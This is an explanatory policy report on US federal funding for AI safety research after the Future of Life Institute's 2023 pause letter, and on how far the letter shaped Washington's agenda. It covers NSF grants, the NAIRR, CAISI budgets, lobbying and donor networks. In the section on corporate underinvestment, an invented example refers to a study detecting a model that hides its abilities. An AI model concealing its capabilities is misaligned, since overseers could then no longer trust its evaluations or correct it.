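In its sixth recommendation, FLI asked governments to spend significantly more on technical AI safety research and to devote at least a quarter of any national AI laboratory's resources to it. The US government has funded some of this research since 2023, mostly through programmes of around $10 million a year. No federal programme appears to have reserved a fixed share for safety.

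### What FLI asked for

The Future of Life Institute named three kinds of research:

- *Alignment* looks for ways to make AI systems do what people intend, in line with human values.
- *Robustness and assurance* is about designing systems that work reliably in unexpected conditions and letting operators check how well they work.
- *Explainability and interpretability* is about finding out how a model reaches its answers, so that people can judge whether to trust them.

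FLI argued that companies underinvested in all three. Private investors put nearly $100 billion into AI in 2022, but only about 100 people worldwide worked full-time on making it safe and aligned. FLI took the second figure from TIME and noted it was probably a lower bound. Another source gave a much higher number, but counted everyone at organisations that did some safety work, including people who did none themselves.

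The comparison is loose, because it compares people with dollars and the $100 billion also paid for chips, sales staff and much else. But the imbalance was real. If each researcher cost $1 million a year, including computing, 100 researchers would cost 0.1% of what investors put in, and 400 would cost 0.4%.

FLI did not say how large the general increase should be. The 25% rule applied only if governments built national AI laboratories, such as the shared computing resource that a task force created by Congress had proposed in January 2023.

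### The National Science Foundation

The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the computer science research at American universities, announced a safety programme before FLI made its recommendation. NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), a call for proposals issued on 27 February, offered $10 million a year for two years, in grants of up to $1.5 million. Open Philanthropy, a large private funder of work on AI risk, contributed $5 million. If that was part of the planned $20 million, the government was paying for three quarters of the programme.

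That autumn NSF awarded $10.9 million to 11 projects. Most fit under FLI's heading of robustness, and several dealt with robots, self-driving cars or power grids. Only two were clearly about generative AI: a Harvard team planned mathematically grounded safeguards for systems like ChatGPT, and researchers in California and Illinois planned ways to test such systems and align them with human values. None of the project summaries mentions interpretability, although NSF had invited proposals on it. The last deadline for proposals was in January 2024, and NSF has since archived the call.

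NSF's AI institutes received much more. In May 2023 the White House announced $140 million for seven institutes, with up to $20 million for each over five years, according to *NSF Announces $140 Million Investment In Seven Artificial Intelligence Research Institutes*, published by TRAILS, one of the seven. TRAILS, led by the University of Maryland, studies whether people can trust AI and which policies would help. According to the announcement, the other six study cybersecurity, farming and climate, the brain, decisions in emergencies, and education, which has two institutes. FLI had complained in April that no NSF institute worked on the large-scale risks of powerful AI, and the new ones did little to change that.

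In 2025 NSF and two companies put another $100 million into five institutes and a central hub. Most of this money was for uses of AI such as designing molecules and teaching science. One institute, led by Brown University, aims to make AI assistants safer as well as more effective.

### What a quarter would have meant

Executive Order 14110 required NSF to start a pilot of the shared computing resource, the National AI Research Resource. The pilot opened on 24 January 2024 with ten other federal agencies and 25 companies and nonprofits as partners, according to NSF's *Democratizing the future of AI R&D*. The first call for projects gave priority to safe, secure and trustworthy AI, ahead of health care and the environment, but apparently set no quota. Congress had not appropriated money for the full resource, as NSF's *NAIRR Pilot* notes, so the pilot relied on what agencies already had and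 what its partners donated.

The task force had wanted $2.6 billion over six years. FLI's rule would have reserved $650 million of that for safety, or about $108 million a year. At $2 per chip per hour, $108 million would rent about 6,200 chips for a year, enough for three training runs the size of GPT-4. The actual amount of computing would have been smaller, because the resource also needed staff, data and user support. Even so, university researchers could have trained large models and examined their internals themselves, instead of studying only the models companies let them use.

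Congress did not fund the plan, so a quarter of its funding would have been $0. The table also applies FLI's percentage to two actual budgets, although neither was for a national AI laboratory. The figure for NSF's total AI spending comes from GovCIO.

| Budget | Amount per year | A quarter | Identified for safety or testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task force's plan | $433 million | $108 million | None, because Congress did not fund it |
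| NSF's AI spending, fiscal 2023 | Over $800 million | Over $200 million | About $10 million |
| NIST's AI work, fiscal 2026 | At least $55 million | About $14 million | Up to $10 million |

NSF's safety programme received little more than 1% of the agency's AI spending. Some of NSF's other grants probably helped with safety too, but they would have had to total $190 million to bring the share up to a quarter. NIST came much closer to a quarter, though its testing centre also does work that has little to do with safety.

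Spending $200 million well in 2023 would have been difficult, because few people worked on AI safety. Money attracts researchers, but they take years to train. Universities would also have had a strong incentive to relabel ordinary AI projects as safety research. Raising the share gradually to 25%, with outside reviewers deciding what counted, would have been more realistic.

The research resource continued after the change of president. FedScoop reported that it remained a priority even as NSF cancelled hundreds of grants in other areas. In September 2026 NSF set up a permanent operations centre for it, with $35 million over five years. The pilot had supported more than 800 projects by then, but NSF did not say in its announcement how many were about safety.

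A bill to establish the resource in law stalled in 2025 despite support from both parties. The House Science Committee approved a version 29–0 in June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, worried that advanced AI research might otherwise happen only "behind closed doors" at large companies.

### The testing centre's budget

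Congress provided up to $10 million for NIST's AI Safety Institute in fiscal 2024, and the same for its successor, the testing centre CAISI, in fiscal 2026, which ended in September. The 2026 wording, as quoted by Federal Budget IQ, gives NIST "no less than" $55 million for AI research and lets it spend "up to" $10 million of that on CAISI. FLI had wanted a minimum for safety, but Congress set one only for AI research in general and capped the amount for CAISI. For comparison, Anthropic spent about $10 million on computing every two hours in the third quarter of 2026.

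The Trump administration has asked to raise CAISI's budget from $11 million to $28 million in fiscal 2027, even though it wanted to cut NIST's laboratory programmes from $844 million to $729 million (Gates and Szakal, 2026, *NIST Budget Update*). The extra money would pay for tests for cybersecurity, chemical and biological threats, but also for studying Chinese models and promoting American AI abroad.

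In June 2026 the House Science Committee approved a bill to authorise $20 million a year for the centre until 2032. Obernolte called this insufficient and proposed $100 million, but withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew the right amount. The bill only authorises the funding, which Congress has to appropriate separately.

A larger budget would not necessarily produce more public knowledge. By November 2026 the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) said that staff had been told to report informally to a White House office, and that the centre had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Secret tests can still help the government decide what to do about a model, but university researchers and smaller companies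 cannot build on unpublished results.

### The $32 billion target

The May 2024 roadmap from Schumer's forums set a far larger target of at least $32 billion a year for AI research and innovation outside defence, "as soon as possible". The senators took the figure from a national security commission and did not reserve a share for safety. In its reply, the Future of Life Institute asked that some research money for critical infrastructure carry safety requirements, and that the research resource pay for secure places to test AI. The reply's summary of recommendations did not repeat the 25% rule.

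Congress never came close to the $32 billion target, which is more than three and a half times NSF's fiscal 2026 budget for all fields of science. Congress had to reject a proposed cut of more than half to keep that budget at $8.75 billion, according to ASME's *Congress Finalizes Most FY 2026 Appropriations*.

The Trump administration has endorsed much of the research FLI wanted. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended a programme on interpretability, control and robustness, led by DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, but did not attach a budget. A year later the government pledged $5 billion for using AI in scientific research, a different goal from making AI safe, while its senior science adviser said that overall federal research funding would fall in 2027 (Kovac 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*).

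Fiscal 2027 began in October without a final budget. On 12 November, the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released a draft that would give NSF $8.8 billion and NIST $1.1 billion. The committee's summary of the draft gives no figure for AI safety. Temporary funding runs out on 11 December, and the Stand Up for Science Foundation described the final amounts as unsettled.

### Why companies might spend too little

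The economic argument for public funding is that a company pays the full cost of its research but gets only part of the benefit. Suppose a $5 million study would show how to detect a model that hides its abilities. It would save Larch, the invented company from earlier examples, $3 million in accidents. It would also save each of Larch's four competitors $3 million and the public $15 million. The study is worth $30 million in total, but Larch would lose $2 million by paying for it alone.

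The five companies could profitably share the cost, since together they would save $15 million, but each would prefer the other four to pay. Larch might be more willing to pay if it could keep the result secret and advertise a safer model, but its competitors' models would then stay as dangerous as before. A public grant that requires the researchers to publish solves both problems.

This argument does not apply to all safety research, because some of it makes products better. One example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and the developer trains the model to produce the kind they prefer. Researchers worried about safety helped invent the method, and it became an essential part of ChatGPT. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to answers from GPT-3, which was more than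 100 times as large.

Some research improves safety mainly as a side effect of improving ordinary performance. Public money for it would have sped up the race that FLI wanted to slow, and would have been unnecessary because companies had strong commercial reasons to fund it themselves. The sensible response is to fund research that companies would neglect. NSF's 2023 programme tried to do this by excluding proposals for the first kind of research. Reviewers cannot always tell safety research from performance research, since understanding how a model works can also help someone build a stronger one, but they could reject the obvious cases.

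### Do companies now pay for it themselves?

Companies pay for much more safety research than they did in 2023. In autumn 2026, Anthropic moved 100 or more technical staff towards safety and security. That is as many people as FLI counted as safety researchers worldwide, though not all of the Anthropic staff are researchers.

The field as a whole has grown more slowly than that suggests. Stephen McAleese estimated that about 300 people worked full-time on technical AI safety in 2022. In *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, he put the number at about 600, with another 500 working on governance and other non-technical questions. By his estimates, the technical field doubled in three years, whereas comparing 600 with FLI's figure would suggest a sixfold increase. The field has probably grown further since, but headcount is a less useful measure now that AI does some of the work.

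Spending on AI has grown much faster. Anthropic's computing bill for the third quarter of 2026 alone was about a tenth of what all private investors put into AI in 2022.

Companies can also withdraw their support. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a new safety team 20% of the computing power it had secured, to be used over four years. This was close to the quarter FLI proposed, though it applied to a private laboratory. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, and *Fortune* reported that the team never received the promised share. Congress could also cancel a public programme, but it would have to do so openly.

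The best reason for public funding in 2026 is independence. A company's own researchers may do excellent work, but their employer decides what they study and publish. Private donors can fund outsiders too. In early 2025, Open Philanthropy planned to spend about $40 million on technical safety research in five months, four times what NSF's programme offered in a year. Outside researchers also need access to the most capable models, which funding alone does not provide. Public grants would achieve more if Congress also required companies to admit independent evaluators, as Amodei has proposed.

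The federal government funds safety research in a much weaker form than FLI wanted, mainly through the testing centre's budget. NSF adopted a safety programme, but it no longer accepts proposals. No federal official seems to have taken up the 25% rule, and no federal bill seems to include it.

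## How much Washington's agenda owed to the letter

FLI's letter probably made it easier for people in Washington to talk about the dangers of AI, but it is much harder to show that the letter changed what the government did. Most of the federal measures that resemble FLI's recommendations grew out of work that began before March 2023, and the rest have other plausible causes.

### What would count as evidence

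An official's statement that the letter was a reason for a decision is good evidence of influence. Wording carried over from the letter or the policy paper into a bill is better evidence, because officials sometimes mention a famous document without acting on it. Access to senators is weaker evidence, since they listen to many people and ignore most of them. Timing cannot prove influence but can rule it out, because the letter cannot have started something that was already happening.

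The other causes also have to be weak. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the chance of Senate hearings on AI in spring 2023 was 90% without the letter and 95% with it. Then the letter made the difference in only one of every 19 cases in which hearings took place (0.05 ÷ 0.95). If it raised the chance of a federal rule on training runs from 20% to 30%, it made the difference in one of every three cases in which the rule was adopted. An unusual measure is therefore better evidence of the letter's influence than a hearing that ChatGPT would probably have brought about anyway.

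### What was already under way

In the policy paper, FLI wrote that its proposals "largely reflect a broader consensus among AI policy experts". If so, officials could have gotten the same ideas from many other people. The table shows what the federal government was already doing about each proposal.

| FLI's recommendation | Before the letter | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Audits and certification | October 2022: the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights recommends independent evaluation | April 2023: the Commerce Department asks the public about audits |
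| Conditions on computing power | January 2021: President Trump orders identity checks on foreign cloud customers. October 2022: export controls on chips | October 2023: Executive Order 14110 requires reports on large training runs |
| National AI agency | January 2023: Representative Lieu proposes a commission to consider one | September 2023: the Blumenthal–Hawley framework proposes an oversight body |
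| Strict liability | Apparently nothing. In February 2023 a Supreme Court justice doubted that Section 230 covers AI-written text | September 2025: the AI LEAD Act proposes a narrower version |
| Watermarks in models | Apparently nothing | July 2023: companies promise to protect unreleased weights |
| Safety research | February 2023: NSF opens a safety programme | From 2024: Congress funds a testing institute |
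| Content provenance | December 2020: Congress orders research on detecting synthetic media | July 2023: companies promise to mark audio and visual content |

Five of the seven recommendations had a federal predecessor, though often a much weaker one. The other two, strict liability and watermarks in models, were new to Washington, and the government has adopted neither. If FLI had set the federal agenda, at least one of them should have got further.

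Some of the steps in the right-hand column were also in preparation before the letter. The Commerce Department published its questions about audits two weeks after the letter became public and a day before the policy paper. Agencies usually take weeks or months to draft and clear such a notice, so FLI is very unlikely to have prompted it.

The duty to report large training runs is the part of Washington's agenda that the letter most plausibly influenced. No federal rule had covered training inside the United States, FLI had asked for oversight of it, and President Biden ordered the reports seven months after the letter. But FLI had not suggested the threshold of 10²⁶ operations, and it had wanted risk assessments rather than reports. Others also wanted oversight of computing power. In 2022, Anthropic employees had helped write a proposal for monitoring it, and in May 2023 Microsoft called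 for licensed data centres whose operators would check their customers.

### How officials explained themselves

The White House noticed the letter quickly. Karine Jean-Pierre, the press secretary, said on 30 March that it raised "a number of challenges" that the administration's blueprint already addressed, according to Fox News' *White House responds to concerns about AI development*. She would not say whether the administration wanted Congress to regulate AI. Ambrose (2023) reported that President Biden also pointed to the blueprint when he met his science advisers five days later. The blueprint dated from the year before, so citing it in reply acknowledged the letter without following it.

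Arati Prabhakar, Biden's science adviser, later said in E&E News' *Her job* that the thinking behind Executive Order 14110 covered safety and security, discrimination, privacy, civil liberties and jobs. The letter does not mention discrimination or privacy, but both are among the five principles in the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. Prabhakar's office also had an AI staff before the letter. In *Testimony of Arati Prabhakar* (2023), she told a House subcommittee that her office housed the National AI Initiative Office, which Congress had created.

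When Gary Marcus and Cory Booker discussed the pause in the Senate in May 2023, they mainly agreed that it was not happening. Neither the Blumenthal–Hawley framework nor the executive order names FLI, and neither obviously copies FLI's wording.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) may have followed others on licensing. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, proposed a licensing agency to the Senate on 16 May 2023, and Microsoft made a similar proposal on 25 May. FLI had not used the word for its own proposals in April, but on 30 May its *FLI on “A Statement on AI Risk” and Next Steps* (2023) called for "rigorous auditing and licensing regimes". Although FLI could have thought of licensing without Altman, because its earlier idea of certification was similar, senators heard about licences from him before FLI asked for them.

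### Schumer's forums

Chuck Schumer announced a plan for AI legislation on 13 April 2023, the day after FLI published the policy paper. He had already circulated a draft among AI experts, so the paper cannot have prompted the plan. In June he announced the AI Insight Forums. Over the autumn, he and his colleagues Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young invited more than 150 people to nine forums.

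| Date in 2023 | Subject |
|---|---|
| 13 September | Opening meeting |
| 24 October | Innovation |
| 1 November | The workforce; high-impact uses of AI |
| 8 November | Elections and democracy; privacy and liability |
| 29 November | Transparency and copyright |
| 6 December | Long-term risk and alignment; national security |

Signatories of the letter were well represented at Schumer's nine meetings. Elon Musk came to the first, along with Altman, Mark Zuckerberg and Bill Gates, none of whom had signed. Schumer said afterwards that everyone had raised a hand when he asked whether government should help regulate AI. Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell attended the session on long-term risk, but so did Andrew Ng, who had opposed the pause. Only one of the meetings was mainly about the dangers that had most worried FLI.

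Max Tegmark spoke for FLI at the innovation forum. In *Written Statement of Dr. Max Tegmark* (2023), he argued that today's general-purpose systems could deliver nearly all the benefits people expected from AI, so nobody needed to build systems too powerful to control. He also argued that regulation protects innovation. He wrote that the United States authorised no new nuclear plants for more than 30 years after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, and that better oversight could probably have prevented both the accident and the backlash.

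He asked Congress for five things:

1. Independent audits and licences before deployment, with the developer having to prove that a system is suitable. Licences would also limit the publication of model weights, and nobody would get one for "uncontrollable AI" until there were sufficient protocols to keep it in check.
2. Mandatory cybersecurity standards, and registration of large training runs and of large purchases or rentals of computing power.
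3. A central federal authority to regulate general-purpose AI and advise other agencies.
4. Liability for developers of advanced general-purpose systems, with no protection from Section 230.
5. More money for safety research, for tests of dangerous abilities and for ways to limit the harm.

Tegmark described the six-month pause but did not ask the senators to impose one. He also left out both kinds of watermark and the 25% rule for safety research, and he asked for liability without specifying strict liability. His requests on licences and Section 230 were new since April, but Blumenthal and Hawley had proposed action on both before FLI did.

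His statement came six days before Biden signed Executive Order 14110, too late for the forum to have had much effect on the order. The forums' main product was the Senate roadmap of May 2024, in which senators asked committees to "consider a capabilities-based AI risk regime" and acknowledged the uncertainty around artificial general intelligence. That is close to FLI's thinking, although other participants held similar views. For most risks, the senators preferred rules on particular uses of AI.

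In its June 2024 reply, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) called the roadmap "a significant achievement in bipartisan consensus" but complained that it lacked urgency. FLI objected that the senators had asked committees to think further about possible frameworks instead of supplying them. It again asked for licences and a federal authority, which it suggested could start inside the Energy or Commerce Department. It also wanted legal protection for employees who report unsafe practices. FLI had to repeat so many of its requests because the forums had not produced what it wanted.

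### Lobbyists and donors

FLI was lobbying in Washington well before the letter. ProPublica's *Lobbying by Future of Life Institute* lists work on spending and science bills from the 2021 budget onwards, including a 2021 bill that Schumer sponsored. One of FLI's lobbyists, Tony Samp, had been a senior policy adviser to Heinrich, later one of the four senators behind the forums. FLI could therefore reach people in the Senate without relying on the letter's fame. FLI lobbied for more spending on AI safety research and a stronger NIST risk framework, according to InfluenceWatch's *Future of Life Institute (FLI)*.

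FLI spent little on lobbying compared with the large technology companies. Congress.wiki's *Future of Life Institute* lists about $450,000 in FLI filings through the law firm Dentons up to March 2026. The full figure is higher because FLI also used other lobbying firms. Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying in 2022 alone, though that covered every issue that concerned them. Lobbyists earned almost $92 million from AI work in nine months of 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Lobbying Soars in Washington Among Big Firms and Upstarts*.

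A larger network of donors shared many of FLI's worries. In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying for more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Lazzaro (2023) summarised the findings in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*. Heinrich, Rounds, Young and Blumenthal each had a fellow working on AI or a related issue, and Blumenthal's had come straight from OpenAI. A 1970 law allows such arrangements, but critics saw a conflict of interest and feared that the fellows would draw Congress away from rules on present harms. Lazzaro gives no reply from Open Philanthropy or the fellows, and no example of a fellow changing a decision.

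*The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* (Matsakis, 2023) describes several new groups with similar aims, most of them linked to effective altruism. Eric Gastfriend said he was funding his group, Americans for Responsible Innovation, entirely by himself. Daniel Colson said anonymous donors from technology and finance had provided the first funds for his AI Policy Institute. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy and the Center for a New American Security did not respond to questions about their funding.

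FLI had only a small financial connection to this network. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute* records $626,000 in grants for general support between 2017 and 2020, about a thousandth of what Vitalik Buterin gave FLI in 2021. If the fellows did influence the Senate's plans, that was mostly because of Open Philanthropy, not the letter.

The argument about donors continued into 2026. The *New York Post* reported a claim by the Bull Moose Project, a conservative group, that a network of donors had given more than $611 million to candidates, political groups and AI safety organisations, including FLI. Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* called the *Post*'s account deceptive. Buterin, FLI's largest donor, said in March 2026 that he was no longer aligned with FLI because it had moved too far from the technical plans it had originally shown him, according to *Vitalik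 Warns of 'Authoritarian' Outcomes in AI Lobbying* (2026).

### ChatGPT, the companies and the Statement on AI Risk

ChatGPT is the strongest rival explanation for Washington's agenda. Members of Congress, their staff and their constituents could try it from November 2022, four months before the letter. The letter was a reaction to ChatGPT and GPT-4, and without them it is hard to imagine 30,000 people signing it or senators holding hearings about it.

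The companies also asked for regulation, and the White House worked closely with them. Fortune's *White House science adviser says new safeguards against A.I. risks will be coming* (2023) reported that Prabhakar was relying partly on the cooperation of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta. Seven companies made voluntary commitments in July 2023, but none promised to pause. What the companies were willing to promise explains the content of these commitments better than FLI's list does.

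The nonprofit Center for AI Safety published the Statement on AI Risk on 30 May 2023. Its one sentence says that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It was easy to sign because it called for no specific action. Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed it, though none of them had signed the pause letter. So did Gates, who had opposed the pause, and Geoffrey Hinton, who had left Google that month to speak freely about AI's dangers.

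A warning from the people building the technology was harder for politicians to dismiss than one from outsiders. Critics also credit the statement with influence. AlgorithmWatch's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* points out that earlier official documents on AI risks had not mentioned the collapse of society, but by September 2023 the president of the European Commission was repeating the statement's words.

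FLI supported the Center for AI Safety's statement but did not write it. Tegmark could reasonably argue that the pause letter had made it easier for executives to sign the statement two months later. But when the Center published the statement, it said that people still found it difficult to voice concern about AI's most severe risks, which suggests that the letter had not fully removed that difficulty.

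### What researchers have measured

No published study appears to isolate the letter's effect on news coverage, public opinion or legislation. For news coverage, *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) comes closest. It examines 5,846 articles from the six months before and after ChatGPT's launch, using software to sort sentences by theme and hand checks on a sample. Coverage of AI rose tenfold after the launch and dealt more with danger. The later period included GPT-4's release and about two months after the letter, so the letter may have contributed to these changes, but the figures do not show how much.

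A daily count of articles would help only a little in isolating the letter's effect, because FLI published it two weeks after GPT-4 came out and about a month before Hinton left Google. Struckman and Kupiec called the public reaction to the letter "explosive", which fits the amount of press it received but is not a measurement.

*Unveiling the American Public Opinion on AI Moratorium* surveyed 300 Americans in April 2023, in six groups of 50, before and after showing them news items. One was a CNN interview in which Russell explained why AI experiments should pause. This design can show whether an item changes the minds of people who have just watched it, but not how many Americans had heard of the letter or changed their views because of it. The groups were also so small that a result near 50% has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points.

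Researchers sometimes treat the letter and the Statement on AI Risk as a single event. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) calls both "the Pause letters", although the statement does not mention a pause, and cites a survey in which 59% of 2,407 Americans supported them. That figure cannot separate the letter's effect from the statement's.

### A success, a failure or a distraction?

Tegmark considers the letter a success. He told Albergotti (2023), in *Author of ‘pause AI’ letter reflects on its impact*, that his main goal was to "make people feel safe having the conversation" about slowing down, and that he had never expected an immediate pause. He credited the letter with Senate hearings and with making politicians comfortable asking questions. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) went further in *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation on Advanced AI* (2023), saying the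 letter had "kicked off the global conversation about AI risk". It listed the hearings, White House meetings and a stronger draft of the EU's AI Act among the developments since the letter.

That list shows what came after the letter, but not whether the letter caused it. The narrower claim that some of the letter's signatories helped change the mood in Washington is more believable. In March, the White House press secretary laughed at a question about extinction. Two months later, when asked about the Statement on AI Risk, she said the country had to mitigate AI's risks before it could benefit from the technology. Several of the people who helped change the mood had signed only the statement.

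Others judged the letter by its results. Marcus, who had signed it, wrote six months later that there had been plenty of talk and photo opportunities but "No new laws have passed." The Decoder's *MIT professor behind famous "AI pause letter" still thinks a pause is needed* noted that the letter had led to no serious plans for a pause. FLI had complained in May that there was "no hint of a pause, or even a slowdown". Both judgements can be right, because people can talk much more openly about a danger without doing much about it.

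Harsher critics say the letter did harm by drawing attention away from discrimination, surveillance and other present problems. Federal policy does not fit this claim well, since Executive Order 14110 covered civil rights, privacy and workers as well as dangerous models, and Congress passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which addresses a harm that victims were already suffering. The letter may still have taken up hearing time and newspaper space that critics would have used better, but nobody has measured this.

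Critics also say that talk of extinction serves AI companies. *Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural* (2023) collects their arguments that it makes the companies' products sound powerful, attracts investment, and lets them call for regulation while avoiding rules on less dramatic technology. *Measuring the Machine* adds that some of the main signatories ran AI companies and could have paused development themselves. These objections apply much better to the Statement on AI Risk, which the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed, than to the pause letter. None of them signed the letter, which asked their companies to stop their most valuable work.
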